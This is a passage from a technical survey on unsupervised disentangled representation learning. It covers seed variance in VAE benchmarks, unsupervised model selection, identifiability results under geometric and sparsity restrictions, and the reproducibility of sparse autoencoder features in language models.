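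Samples can be nearly independent even when their means are not. Suppose two coordinates have means with a variance of 0.1 each and a correlation of 0.9, and the encoder adds independent noise with a variance of 0.9. Each sampled coordinate then has a variance of 1, matching the prior. The noise leaves the covariance at 0.09, so the correlation between the samples is only 0.09. For two Gaussian variables with correlation $\rho$, total correlation equals $-\tfrac12 \ln(1 - \rho^2)$. This is 0.83 for the means and 0.004 for the samples, so noise alone can almost eliminate a penalty on the samples' total correlation.

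Uncorrelated means did not produce disentanglement either, which agrees with the theorem. DIP-VAE-I's means were uncorrelated throughout, but it did no better than the other methods on most scores.

### How much depended on the method?

The six methods' score ranges overlapped heavily, and no method was consistently the best. On Cars3D, a run with a poor regularization strength and a lucky random seed often beat a run with a good strength and an unlucky seed.

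Locatello and colleagues predicted each model's score as the average score for its method. This explained 37% of the variance in scores, averaged over datasets and metrics. Predicting from both the method and the regularization strength explained 59%. The other 41% is variation between runs that differ only in their random seed.

The averages hide large differences. For DCI disentanglement, the shares of the variance were as follows.

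| Dataset | Method | Added by the strength | Seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | 41% | 36% | 23% |
| dSprites, random colours | 39% | 41% | 20% |
| dSprites, noisy background | 21% | 21% | 58% |
| dSprites, *The Scream* | 50% | 24% | 26% |
| Shapes3D | 21% | 57% | 22% |
| Cars3D | 36% | 33% | 31% |
| SmallNORB | 71% | 18% | 11% |

The results also depend on the metric. On Cars3D, method and strength together explained 69% of the variance in DCI disentanglement but only 4% of the variance in the BetaVAE score. These percentages don't show how large the variance was, so the seed can account for the other 96% even if the BetaVAE score hardly varies.

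Locatello and colleagues concluded that random seeds and regularization strengths matter more than the method. Together, seeds and strengths do account for more of the variance in scores, 63% on average compared with the method's 37%. But strength alone adds only 22 percentage points, which brings the total for method and strength to 59%. The extended version of the paper repeats the 37% and 59% figures, although the entries in its table average 43% and 64%. The increase comes mostly from the interventional robustness score, which depends much more on method and strength than the other scores do.

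Later work confirms that the random seed can greatly affect results, though not for every method. *A Multi-Level Causal Intervention Framework for Mechanistic Interpretability in Variational Autoencoders* (2025) reports that the DCI score of β-VAE on dSprites ranged from 0.157 to 0.471 across seeds. FactorVAE's score on Shapes3D varied much less, with a standard deviation of 0.031.

### Choosing a model without labels

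Because runs vary so much, a method is useful in practice only if one can identify the good ones. Computing disentanglement metrics requires labels, and anyone with enough labels to do that could also train on them. Locatello and colleagues therefore tried three ways to find good runs without labels.

The researchers first looked for a rule of thumb for choosing the penalty strength, but no strength was reliably good, even for a single method. They then checked quantities that need no labels, such as the reconstruction error, the value of the training objective and the total correlation of the codes. Some of these were related to disentanglement on some datasets, but they found no consistent pattern.

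Finally, they tested whether settings that work on a labelled dataset also work on an unlabelled one. They picked a seed, a metric and a dataset at random and chose the method and strength with the highest score. Then they compared a model trained with those settings and a different seed to a randomly chosen model. The table shows how often the chosen settings did at least as well over 10,000 trials.

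| | Same dataset | Different dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Same metric | 80.7% | 59.3% |
| Different metric | 62.6% | 54.9% |

Settings with no advantage would succeed about half the time, or slightly more because ties count as successes. Reaching 80.7% requires labels for the dataset in question, and even then the chosen settings lost to a random model in about one trial in five. The right-hand column applies to someone with an unlabelled dataset. If they also care about a property that the original metric did not measure, the advantage almost disappears. The extended version gives similar figures, from 81.9% down to 52.7%.

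Good settings transferred between dSprites and its randomly coloured version, whose images share most of their structure. But even if settings transferred perfectly, researchers could not use them to tell which random seeds had produced good runs.

### What the theorem predicts and what it doesn't

As the theorem suggests, the reconstruction error was a poor guide. The full training objective also depends on the encoder, so it could still have favoured disentangled codes on these datasets. It took experiments to show that it did not do so consistently.

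The theorem also does not determine whether results differ between seeds. A method with a strong bias could return the same code in every run, whether or not that code was disentangled. The theorem would still hold if all 12,600 models had received perfect scores, because their biases would have suited these datasets. The low scores in the experiment do not show that every unsupervised method must fail on such images.

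### Looking for agreement between runs

Duan, Matthey and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised Model Selection for Variational Disentangled Representation Learning*, proposed a way to choose models without labels. They assume that for a given dataset and type of VAE, disentangled codes resemble one another, while each entangled code mixes the factors differently. If two runs with different seeds return the same coordinates, apart from order and sign, both codes are probably disentangled.

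Their method, *Unsupervised Disentanglement Ranking* (UDR), works as follows:

1. Train models with several settings and many seeds for each setting.
2. Compare each model with others that have the same settings but different seeds.
3. For each pair, measure the similarity $R_{ab}$ between coordinate $a$ of one model and coordinate $b$ of the other, ignoring the sign.
4. Calculate a score for each pair, and give each model the median of its scores.

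The score for a pair is

$$\frac{1}{d_1 + d_2} \left[ \sum_b \frac{\max_a R_{ab}^2}{\sum_a R_{ab}} + \sum_a \frac{\max_b R_{ab}^2}{\sum_b R_{ab}} \right],$$

where $d_1$ and $d_2$ are the numbers of coordinates that carry information in the two models, and the outer sums include only those coordinates. Suppose each model has two such coordinates. If the codes match exactly except for their order, each row and column of $R$ contains a 1 and a 0, and the score is 1. If one code is a rotation of the other by 45 degrees, all four correlations are about 0.71, and the score falls to about 0.35.

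Duan and colleagues tested UDR on 5,400 models, using the same six methods with six strengths and 50 seeds on each of three datasets. For dSprites and Shapes3D, they used the models that Locatello and colleagues had already trained. The rank correlation between UDR and four metrics that need labels was 0.54 on average, and rose to 0.60 when they also compared models across settings. The four metrics correlated with one another at 0.67 on average, so UDR agreed with them almost as well as they agreed among themselves. In one test, comparing each model with only five others gave a correlation of 0.51, and comparing it with 45 gave 0.61.

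These correlations make UDR more useful than the quantities Locatello and colleagues had tried, but they leave much uncertainty about any single model. If only one of 50 random seeds produces a disentangled model, that model resembles none of the others and scores badly. Models that encode only some of the factors often score higher than models that encode all of them, because existing methods tend to separate factors more cleanly when they drop some. UDR also assumes that each factor is a single number that rises or falls steadily, which rules out cyclic factors such as orientation.

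The theorem applies to UDR too. Agreement between runs shows which code a method tends to learn, but a method could consistently learn one that mixes the factors a person would name. Duan and colleagues accept this, and count a code as disentangled if it recovers any one of the plausible sets of independent factors. They criticise the usual metrics for accepting only one set. In the extended version of their paper, Locatello and colleagues suggest UDR as a way to find stable settings, but still call unsupervised model selection an unsolved problem.

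### Other data and newer methods

Locatello and colleagues list several limits of their study. It covers only images, most of them synthetic, with a few independent factors whose values are all equally common. They did not vary the architecture, the number of latent dimensions or the batch size, and their batches were much smaller than those in the original papers on β-TCVAE and DIP-VAE. Other regularisation strengths might also have favoured particular methods. The largest β was 16, whereas Higgins and colleagues used 20 and 250 on some other datasets. On the version of dSprites with *The Scream*, the reconstructions lost the object's shape altogether, so the low scores there are partly due to missing information.

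*A Unified Latent Space Disentanglement VAE Framework with Robust Disentanglement Effectiveness Evaluation* (2026) reports that VAE methods that work for images may be ineffective for tabular data.

*Disentangled Representation Learning via Modular Compositional Bias* reports a more recent comparison that includes newer types of model. It tests its own method and seven others, with ten seeds for each. The table shows the mean and spread of DCI disentanglement for six of these eight methods.

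| Method | Cars3D | Shapes3D | MPI3D |
|---|---|---|---|
| FactorVAE | 0.16 ± 0.02 | 0.61 ± 0.08 | 0.24 ± 0.05 |
| β-TCVAE | 0.14 ± 0.02 | 0.61 ± 0.11 | 0.24 ± 0.06 |
| InfoGAN-CR | 0.02 ± 0.01 | 0.48 ± 0.06 | 0.24 ± 0.06 |
| DisCo | 0.27 ± 0.04 | 0.71 ± 0.05 | 0.29 ± 0.02 |
| DisDiff-VQ | 0.23 ± 0.02 | 0.72 ± 0.01 | 0.34 ± 0.06 |
| The paper's own method | 0.37 ± 0.07 | 0.84 ± 0.11 | 0.46 ± 0.05 |

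The newest methods improve on the older VAEs by more than the usual spread between seeds, so the choice of method matters more here than it did among the six VAE variants. But even the best method scores far below perfect on Cars3D and MPI3D. A method can also still do well on one metric and badly on another. On Cars3D, FactorVAE gets 0.91 on the FactorVAE score but only 0.16 on DCI. On MPI3D, its FactorVAE score is 0.15, barely above the 0.14 expected from guessing among seven factors.

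*Disentanglement Beyond Static vs. Dynamic* (2025) compares six methods on six sequence datasets, including videos, melodies and air-quality measurements. On animated characters, β-VAE scored 0.66 on one of the benchmark's main measures and an ordinary VAE scored 0.64, so β-VAE's stronger penalty made little difference. Another method, SSM-SKD, scored 0.94.

### Do disentangled codes make later tasks easier?

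Locatello and colleagues also tested whether disentangled codes reduce the number of examples needed to learn a new task. They chose a simple task, predicting the value of each factor from the code. They trained two standard classifiers, logistic regression and boosted trees, on 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 labelled examples.

On the dSprites datasets, and to some extent on Shapes3D, models with higher disentanglement scores also allowed more accurate predictions. On other datasets, this correlation was weaker or absent. The correlation doesn't show that disentanglement improved the predictions, because some metrics also give higher scores to codes that contain more information about the factors.

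The measure of learning from few examples was the accuracy with 100 examples divided by the accuracy with 10,000. More disentangled representations did not reliably have a higher ratio. Boosted trees on Shapes3D were an exception when disentanglement was measured with MIG or DCI.

This ratio is a rough measure because it doesn't reflect overall accuracy. A code that gives 30% accuracy with either number of examples has a ratio of 1, while a code that gives 60% with the smaller number and 90% with the larger has a ratio of 0.67, even though it is more accurate in both cases. Locatello and colleagues found that some AnnealedVAE models had high ratios because they did badly with both few and many examples. They also warn that their null result might not hold for models that disentangle more reliably, or for tasks that depend more on how a code arranges its information.

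van Steenkiste, Schmidhuber and colleagues (2019), in *Are Disentangled Representations Helpful for Abstract Visual Reasoning?*, tested such a task. Their puzzles resemble Raven's Progressive Matrices, a type of intelligence test. Each shows a 3×3 grid of pictures with the last one missing, and the solver must choose the right picture from six candidates. In each row, between one and three factors stay the same. For example, every object in a row might have the same colour, though the colour can differ from row to row. The solver has to work out from the first two rows which factors stay constant, then apply the rule to the third.

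The researchers trained 360 encoders with the same six methods, on Shapes3D and a modified dSprites. They trained ten reasoning networks on the codes from each encoder, 3,600 in all. During the first 20,000 training steps, networks trained on more disentangled codes were more accurate. The BetaVAE and FactorVAE scores predicted this advantage best, while MIG and SAP predicted it only weakly. Having each coordinate depend on only one factor therefore seems to help with the puzzles more than storing each factor in a single coordinate.

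By 100,000 steps, the relationship between disentanglement and accuracy had largely disappeared. Reconstruction error had become a better predictor of accuracy, presumably because the networks had learned to use entangled codes and were limited mainly by missing information. The benefit of disentanglement is therefore faster learning. "Few examples" is relative here, since 20,000 steps at 32 new puzzles per step amount to 640,000 puzzles.

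Most of the encoders reconstructed their images well, so differences in how much information they kept are a less likely explanation here than in the simpler task of Locatello and colleagues. The evidence is still a correlation across trained models, and no metric predicted early accuracy perfectly. *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2020) repeated the Shapes3D experiment with models trained using some side information, and again found a benefit only when training examples were scarce.

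Duan and colleagues report benefits in two other settings. Models that UDR ranked highly also tended to allow fairer predictions (rank correlation 0.8). In a reinforcement-learning task, agents tended to learn faster with models that UDR ranked higher (correlation 0.56). The agent with the best-ranked model needed about 66% fewer steps to reach a 90% success rate than the agent with the worst-ranked one. After these results, Locatello and colleagues softened their conclusion. In the extended version of their paper, they write that more disentanglement does not *necessarily* reduce the number of examples needed, and that the benefit may depend on the task and the kind of disentanglement a model achieves.

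### New combinations and correlated factors

Researchers also hoped that disentangled representations would help models handle combinations of factors absent from the training data. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) says that experiments on this question often gave "mixed or limited evidence".

A much more positive recent result comes from a supervised method. In *Winner-Take-All bottlenecks enforce disentangled symbolic representations in multi-task learning* (2026), a network first learned a disentangled code by training on several labelled tasks. The researchers then trained classifiers on examples that excluded a particular pair of factor values, and tested them on that pair. A classifier that used the code scored 0.987 after 100 examples, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while one that used the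 original input scored only 0.917 after 4,400 examples.

This comparison favours the code, which had already benefited from other labelled tasks. The first classifier's result shows that a disentangled code can support classifying new combinations. The second classifier's lower score doesn't show that new combinations are especially difficult for it, because it scored only 0.917 on its own training examples and so had not fully learned the task.

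Locatello and colleagues did not test correlated factors, for which a penalty on total correlation can work against disentanglement. When colour usually matches column in the grid world, the code $(x, c)$ has a total correlation of 0.64 bits, while the mixed code $(x,\ c - x \bmod 4)$ has none. If both codes allow equally good reconstructions, the mixed one scores better on FactorVAE's objective, and a stronger penalty widens the gap.

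## Which restrictions make the factors recoverable without labels?

The spurious solutions behind the impossibility theorem exist because the theorem allows any mixing function. Restricting the mixing functions or the distributions of the factors may exclude all of these solutions, in which case unlabelled data determine the factors.

The earlier example of a 30-degree rotation shows how this can work. Suppose an observation consists of two numbers, an object's position and its colour, and that for one object these are 0.5 and 0.9. In the true model, changing the position and changing the colour move the observation in perpendicular directions. In the spurious solution, changing one latent variable and changing the other move it in directions about 52 degrees apart. A rule that allows only perpendicular directions would reject the spurious solution, even though it fits the data perfectly.

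*Foundations of Independent Component Analysis* (2026) contrasts this kind of rule, which restricts the geometry of the mixing function, with rules that restrict the statistics of the sources.

### Solids, fluids and conformal maps

Geometric rules usually constrain the Jacobian $J$ of the mixing function, whose columns show how the observation changes with each factor. Buchholz and colleagues studied three such rules for independent factors. The table also gives the number of equations each rule imposes at every point when there are three factors.

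| Mixing function | Rule | Equations per point | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal | $J^T J = \lambda^2 I$ | 5 | identifiable |
| Orthogonal | $J^T J$ is diagonal | 3 | locally identifiable |
| Volume-preserving | $\det J = 1$ | 1 | not identifiable |
| Any smooth, reversible function | none | 0 | not identifiable |

A *conformal* map preserves angles. Near each point it rotates space and stretches it equally in all directions, by an amount that can vary from point to point. Buchholz and colleagues proved that if the mixing function is conformal, three or more independent factors are identifiable up to order, sign, a shift and one common scale. At most one factor may be Gaussian, and the densities must meet a mild smoothness condition. With two factors, the theorem instead requires each factor to have a bounded range and a density that stays between two positive constants on that range.

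These results rely on *rigidity*, which means that a condition on a function's derivative at each point restricts the shape of the whole function. In the simplest case, if the Jacobian is a rotation at every point, it must be the same rotation everywhere. Conformal maps are almost as rigid. Liouville proved in 1850 that in three or more dimensions, every conformal map from a space to itself has the form

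$$h(z) = b + \alpha\,\frac{A(z-a)}{|z-a|^{\varepsilon}}, \qquad \varepsilon = 0 \text{ or } 2,$$

where $A$ is an orthogonal matrix, $\alpha$ is a number, and $a$ and $b$ are fixed points. With $\varepsilon = 0$ this is a rotation or reflection with scaling and a shift. With $\varepsilon = 2$ it also turns space inside out around the point $a$.

Suppose two conformal models, with mixing functions $f$ and $g$, fit the same data. The function $h = f^{-1} \circ g$ converts the second model's code into the first's. It is also conformal, so it must have the form given by Liouville's theorem. Independence of the factors rules out the inside-out maps, which leaves the linear problem that ICA already solves.

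Volume-preserving maps have no such rigidity. Buchholz and colleagues compare the earlier case to a rigid solid, which can only shift and turn, and this one to an incompressible fluid, which can be stirred in endless ways. They proved that for any factors with a sufficiently smooth density, a family of other volume-preserving maps produces exactly the same data, so knowing the distribution of the factors in advance doesn't make them recoverable.

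### Why the number of dimensions matters

If the code and the data have the same number of dimensions, Liouville's theorem also applies to the mixing function. A conformal mixing function of three or more factors can then only combine translations, rotations, reflections, scalings and inversions, which makes it too simple to generate images.

Conformal maps are more useful for images, which have many more dimensions than factors. The mixing function can bend the space of factors into a curved surface inside the space of pixels, just as you can roll a flat sheet of paper into a tube without changing any angle on it. This allows a rich class of conformal maps, but $h$ still maps one code to another of the same dimension, so Liouville's theorem still limits it. The results of Buchholz and colleagues therefore carry over to images if the surface is known. They point out that the data determine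 the surface under mild conditions.

The weaker rule of orthogonality is also more plausible in high dimensions, because two directions chosen at random are almost perpendicular. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, the number of pixels in a 64×64 greyscale image, their cosine is typically about 1/64. Gresele and colleagues use this fact to motivate their approach, which assumes that the direction of each factor's influence is independent of the others.

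### Independent mechanism analysis

Gresele and colleagues call the approach *independent mechanism analysis*. It adapts a principle from research on causality, that the parts of a causal process do not carry information about one another. In the earlier example of speakers and microphones, each speaker's position affects how their voice reaches the microphones, and normally nobody arranges one speaker's position to suit the others. This differs from statistical independence, which concerns what the speakers say rather than how their voices reach the microphones.

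The mathematical version requires the columns of the Jacobian to be perpendicular, which is the orthogonal class in the table. The following contrast measures how far a mixing function is from meeting this requirement at a point $s$:

$$c(f, s) = \sum_i \log \left\| \frac{\partial f}{\partial s_i}(s) \right\| - \log |\det J_f(s)|.$$

The sum is the logarithm of the volume of a rectangular box whose sides are as long as the columns. The determinant gives the volume of the slanted box that the columns actually span. The contrast is zero if the columns are perpendicular, because the two volumes are then equal, and positive otherwise. Reordering the factors or relabelling each one separately doesn't change the contrast.

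In the earlier example of the Darmois construction, where $x_1 = s_1 + s_2$ and $x_2 = s_1 - s_2$, the true mixing function has perpendicular columns, $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$, so its contrast is zero. The mixing function of the Darmois solution has a contrast of about 0.11 at the sources $(0.2, 0.6)$. Gresele and colleagues proved that the average contrast is positive for every Darmois solution whenever some of the observed variables depend on each other. If the true mixing function is conformal, the contrast also distinguishes it from spurious solutions that come from rotating Gaussian variables, except for a few special rotations.

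These proofs exclude two well-known families of spurious solutions, but others could still have perpendicular columns. For example, a standard way to generate two independent Gaussian numbers is to draw a random radius and a random angle independently, then convert them to Cartesian coordinates. The radius and angle move the point in perpendicular directions, and so do the Cartesian coordinates. Someone who sees only the points cannot tell which pair generated them. Buchholz and colleagues show that the same problem arises for every smooth distribution that looks the same from all directions.

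They regard such distributions as exceptions and conjecture that orthogonal mixing functions are typically identifiable. They prove a weaker result, called *local identifiability*, about gradual changes to the mixing function. Suppose we smoothly deform the true mixing function, leaving it unchanged near the limits of the factors' ranges. If it remains orthogonal and keeps producing the same distribution of data, then it has not changed at all. General nonlinear functions lack this property, because one can twist a small region inside the factors' range without changing the distribution. Local identifiability doesn't rule out a separate spurious solution that no smooth deformation can reach.

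### A proof for orthogonal maps

Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer, in *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, prove full identifiability for orthogonal maps by adding further conditions. They also allow the factors to be statistically dependent. The mixing function must be reversible and analytic, which means that its behaviour near any one point determines it everywhere. The main conditions are:

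1. **Orthogonality.** At every point, the factors move the observation in perpendicular directions.
2. **No purely joint variation.** Let $R$ be the rotation between the directions of two permitted models. If $R$ stays constant to every order when each factor varies alone, it must also stay constant when several vary together.
3. **All combinations.** Each factor has a bounded range and can take any value in it, whatever the values of the others.

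One proposition covers independent factors, at most one of which is Gaussian. It replaces the condition on combinations with a requirement that the mixing function be well behaved at the extremes of the factors. This requirement excludes the polar solution for Gaussian data, since the angle has no effect when the radius is zero. It also forces the observations to be bounded, which excludes even ordinary linear mixtures of unbounded sources. The other proposition covers dependent factors and assumes all three listed conditions. Both guarantee recovery up to reordering and relabelling.

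The paper uses a ball on a rectangular field to show why combinations of values matter. Cartesian coordinates $(x, y)$ and polar coordinates $(r, \theta)$ are both orthogonal. On a square field with sides of length 1, the ball can be up to 0.71 from the centre diagonally but only 0.5 along the axes. Some combinations of distance and angle are therefore impossible, while all combinations of $x$ and $y$ occur, so of the two systems, only the Cartesian one meets the condition. On a field shaped like a slice of a ring, the polar one would meet it instead.

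For dependent factors, the proof works inwards from the corners of the box that the factors fill:

1. A reversible map from one box to another takes corners to corners and edges to edges.
2. Along an edge, the directions of the two models must therefore line up, apart from their order and signs, so $R$ is constant there.
3. At a corner, $R$ does not change when any single factor varies. By the condition on joint variation, all its derivatives are zero.
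4. Because $R$ is analytic, it is constant everywhere, so each coordinate of one code depends on only one coordinate of the other.

The step from edges to interior depends entirely on the condition about joint variation, and without it the result for dependent factors is false. Suppose the observation is just a position $(x, y)$ in a square with sides of length 1. Define a new first coordinate as

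$$u = x + 0.2 \sin(\pi x) \cos(\pi y),$$

and let a second coordinate $v$ number the curves that cross the lines of constant $u$ at right angles. Halfway across the square, $u$ is 0.7 at the bottom, 0.5 in the middle and 0.3 at the top, so it mixes horizontal and vertical position. But $u$ and $v$ are orthogonal, and all their combinations occur. If the factors can be dependent, $(u, v)$ explains the data as well as $(x, y)$ does.

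The condition on joint variation prevents a class of models from containing both codes, because near a corner their directions differ only when both coordinates change. Formally, it doesn't determine which code to remove. Simon and colleagues interpret it as a requirement on each model: an effect that appeared only when factors varied together would belong to no single factor. This interpretation favours $(x, y)$, whose directions stay constant. It is still an assumption added to the data, and it is harder to justify than orthogonality.

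### The normalizing-flow experiments

To test the theory, Simon and colleagues trained 720 *normalizing flows*, which are reversible networks that assign an exact probability density to each observation. The data had three, six or nine factors, either independent or dependent, mixed by either conformal or more general orthogonal functions. For each combination of these settings, they trained 30 flows with Gresele and colleagues' contrast as a penalty and 30 without it. When the factors were dependent, a quarter of the data came from a uniform distribution so that every combination of factor values could occur.

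All the flows fitted the data about equally well, but only the penalised ones usually recovered the factors. With six independent factors, the penalty raised the mean correlation coefficient from 0.71 to 0.96 and DCI disentanglement from 0.15 to 0.89. Results were similar for dependent factors.

The comparison clearly shows that the penalty helps, but it doesn't test all of the theorem's conditions, because the penalty enforces only orthogonality. When the factors are dependent and the mixing function is conformal, curved codes like $(u, v)$ also fit the data and incur no penalty. Something else about the flows or their training must have favoured the true factors.

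Training also sometimes failed, especially with nine factors, when the learned range of the factors folded over on itself. An additional penalty near the boundary reduced this problem but required some knowledge of the range. The method computes the full Jacobian at every training step, which requires too much computation for images.

### Do real data meet the conditions?

Simon and colleagues present their result as a challenge to the belief that unsupervised disentanglement is impossible, but it is consistent with the theorem of Locatello and colleagues, which allows for methods with suitable inductive biases. Orthogonality is such a bias, and proving that it can be sufficient for disentanglement, together with other conditions, is an advance. Whether it helps in practice depends on how the data were generated.

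Even a simple image can violate it, such as a blurred oval that is three times as long as it is wide and leans like a forward slash. A small step to the right brightens the pixels along the oval's lower right side, and a small step up darkens them. If the blur is Gaussian, the two changes to the image have a cosine of $-0.8$, where orthogonality requires 0, so horizontal and vertical position don't count as separate factors under the theory. Moving the oval along its length and across its width produces orthogonal changes, but if the oval can be anywhere in a square frame, not every combination of those two movements is possible, so this pair of coordinates doesn't meet all the conditions either.

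Simon and colleagues would not count this as evidence against their assumption. They treat orthogonality as part of the definition of a factor, so nobody needs to verify it in a particular dataset. But then the theorem guarantees recovery only of factors that fit this definition, and these can differ from the ones a person would name. They also point to image generators that disentangle better with an orthogonality penalty, and to VAEs, which have a similar built-in tendency toward orthogonality.

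The condition on combinations is easier to check. The standard benchmarks meet a discrete version of it by design, but real datasets often lack some combinations. Simon and colleagues give the example of altitude and temperature, which are correlated in nature, although a heated room on a mountain is an exception. Under their theory, the two can be separated only if the data include such exceptions. If one factor completely determines another, no amount of data will supply the missing combinations.

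### Other restrictions

Another geometric restriction is that each factor affects only some of the observed variables, so the Jacobian contains many zeros. Zheng and colleagues proved in 2022 that, for nonlinear ICA, independent sources are identifiable if each source is the only one that some set of observed variables has in common and the learned Jacobian is as sparse as possible. For instance, if one variable depends on sources 1 and 2 and another on sources 1 and 3, source 1 is the only one they share.

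Nguyen and Fu (2025), in *Diverse Influence Component Analysis*, object that in some data every factor affects every observed variable. They instead require the observed variables to respond to the factors in sufficiently different ways. Roughly, each factor must dominate at least two variables, raising one and lowering the other, so the data need at least twice as many dimensions as there are factors. Their method looks for a perfect reconstruction whose Jacobian spans the largest possible volume, while limiting the total influence on each variable. They prove that this recovers the factors up to order and relabelling, even if the factors are dependent.

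Nguyen and Fu tested the method on randomly generated networks with three factors. With 40 observed variables, the average $R^2$ between true and recovered factors was 0.90, compared with 0.63 for an ordinary autoencoder. The method's score fell to 0.71 with 10 observed variables and 0.55 with three, where the condition cannot hold. On simulated data from 178 genes controlled by five regulating proteins, the method recovered the proteins' activity almost perfectly. Nguyen and Fu designed their artificial mixtures to meet the condition at least approximately, so these results support the theory but don't show how common such data are.

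Other results restrict the distribution of the factors or the form of the decoder:

- **Mixture priors.** Kivva, Rajendran and colleagues (2022) proved that if the latent variables follow a mixture of Gaussians and the decoder is reversible and piecewise linear, the data determine the latent variables up to a linear transformation and a shift. Removing the remaining linear mixing requires further conditions on the Gaussians.
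- **Additive decoders.** Lachapelle, Mahajan and colleagues (2023) studied images that are sums of parts, each depending on its own group of latent variables. They proved that the groups are identifiable if the parts are sufficiently nonlinear and the range of the latent variables has a suitable shape. This suits scenes with several objects that don't overlap, but it can't separate one object's colour from its position, because the effect of moving the object depends on its colour.
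- **Quantised factors.** Barin-Pacela, Ahuja and colleagues (2023) assumed that the density of the factors has sudden jumps at particular values of each factor. A smooth, reversible map preserves these jumps, so they form a grid that the data reveal. One can then recover which interval each factor lies in, but not its exact value.

### Sparse autoencoders on language models

Researchers now use a sparsity assumption on a large scale to interpret language models. A *sparse autoencoder* takes a vector of activations from inside a model and reconstructs it as

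$$\hat h = W z + b,$$

where most entries of $z$ are zero. Each column of $W$ is called a *feature*, and researchers hope that it corresponds to something a person can name, such as legal language or a percent sign. The decoder is linear, but there are usually many more features than dimensions in $h$. The mixing is therefore not reversible, unlike in most of the theory above, and only sparsity can make the features identifiable.

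Extreme sparsity is enough to recover the features without labels. If each vector of activations contained only one feature, the data would lie along separate rays from a common point, and each ray would correspond to one feature. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves that as the features approach this degree of sparsity, the true features become the unique best solution, under a condition on the angles between them. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) proves that the features can be identified when each data point contains a limited number of them and they are nearly perpendicular.

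Nobody has established that real language models meet such conditions. According to *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), it is "poorly understood" whether the features sparse autoencoders learn satisfy the requirements for identifiability. Their encoders are also usually simple, nearly linear functions, which are probably too weak to find the solutions that the existing theory covers.

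Agreement between training runs is indirect evidence of whether a method recovers the factors. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders that differed only in their random seed. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder vectors each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of its match in the other run. On Pythia 160M, a small language model, two autoencoders with about 33,000 features each shared 42% of them. On the larger Llama 3 8B, two autoencoders with 131,000 features each shared 30%. Even with nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of an average run's features appeared in none of the others, and some of those were easy to interpret.

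Autoencoders that penalise the total size of the entries in $z$ agreed more across seeds than those that keep a fixed number of the largest entries. Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreements to a training objective with many local optima, where training can get stuck. Non-identifiability is a separate problem that can also cause differences between seeds, and it would remain even with perfect training.

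Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found signs of non-identifiability. They trained 96 autoencoders on activations from GPT-2, and on average a feature from one run reappeared in another about 75% of the time. This figure isn't directly comparable with the earlier ones, because the model and the number of features differ, and a match required only similar decoder vectors. Most features reappeared either in nearly every run or in almost none. Removing the unstable ones had little effect on the reconstruction, even when the researchers removed four times as many of them as of the stable ones.

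The unstable features rarely reappeared individually, but they spanned much the same subspace in every run. Gerasimov and colleagues also built an artificial dataset with known features confined to a small subspace, and again the autoencoders found the subspace but not the individual features. *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis* describes a similar limit for linear mixtures whose sources depend on one another within groups but not between them. The data are then enough to separate the groups, but not the sources within each group.

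## Why do variational autoencoders often separate factors anyway?

The usual Gaussian prior of a VAE is unchanged by any rotation, so it does not favour a code that separates position and colour over one that mixes them. Yet the latent dimensions of trained VAEs often line up with the true factors.

Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius (2018), in *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)*, traced this separation to a simplification in the encoder. For each image, the encoder returns a mean and a variance for every latent variable but no covariances, so the noise in each latent variable is independent of the noise in the others. The resulting distribution is called a *diagonal posterior* because its covariance matrix is zero off the diagonal. Researchers probably adopted it because it reduces the computation needed for training.

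Using a diagonal posterior breaks the rotational symmetry. Suppose the noise has variance 0.01 in one coordinate and 0.09 in the other. After a 45-degree rotation, both variances are 0.05 and the covariance is 0.04 or -0.04, depending on the direction of rotation. A diagonal posterior cannot represent that covariance, so the rotated model has a lower training objective even though it fits the images equally well.

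### How independent noise favours perpendicular directions

During training, the decoder has to reconstruct each image from a noisy code. Let $J_j$ be column $j$ of the decoder's Jacobian, which shows how the image responds to latent variable $j$, and let $\sigma_j^2$ be the variance of the noise in that variable. If the noise is small, it adds an expected squared error of

$$\sum_j \|J_j\|^2 \sigma_j^2.$$

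The encoder could reduce this error by reducing the noise, but the objective charges for precision. For a standard Gaussian prior, the charge is

$$\frac12 \sum_j \big(\mu_j^2 + \sigma_j^2 - \log \sigma_j^2 - 1\big),$$

where $\mu_j$ is the encoder's mean. When $\sigma_j^2$ is small, the logarithm matters much more than $\sigma_j^2$ itself, so the price of precision depends on the product of the variances. Rolínek and colleagues assume that a trained VAE makes some coordinates precise and fills the others with noise that the decoder ignores. In their experiments, the resulting approximation stayed within 3% of the true charge for more than 90% of training.

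For a given product of variances, the best code adds the least noise where noise would increase the error most. Suppose position has a column of length 3, colour has a perpendicular column of length 1, and the product of the two variances is 0.0001. The best variances are about 0.0033 for position and 0.03 for colour, and the error is $0.03 + 0.03 = 0.06$. Rotating the code by 45 degrees gives both columns a squared length of 5, so the best variances are 0.01 each and the error rises to 0.10.

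In general, the smallest possible error depends on the product of the column lengths. A rotation can change this product but not the volume of the slanted box that the columns span. Gresele and colleagues' contrast compares these two quantities, so the error is smallest when the contrast is zero, which happens when the columns are perpendicular.

Rolínek and colleagues held the quality of the reconstructions fixed and replaced the decoder with a linear approximation around each code. Under these assumptions, they proved that the matrix of this linear approximation has perpendicular columns at every data point in every optimal solution, and that there are no other local optima. Their proof also allows a different rotation for every image, whereas a real network has to fit all the local rotations into one smooth function.

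### Principal components and ties

With a linear decoder $D$, this preference leads to *principal component analysis* (PCA), which finds perpendicular directions in the data in order of how much variance they account for. If the coordinates of the code are uncorrelated and have variance 1, the reconstructions have covariance $DD^T$. When the columns of $D$ are perpendicular, they are eigenvectors of this matrix and therefore the principal directions. *Demystifying Inductive Biases for β-VAE Based Architectures* (Zietlow, Rolínek and Martius, 2021) proved, for a simplified version of the loss, that linear VAEs learn this alignment.

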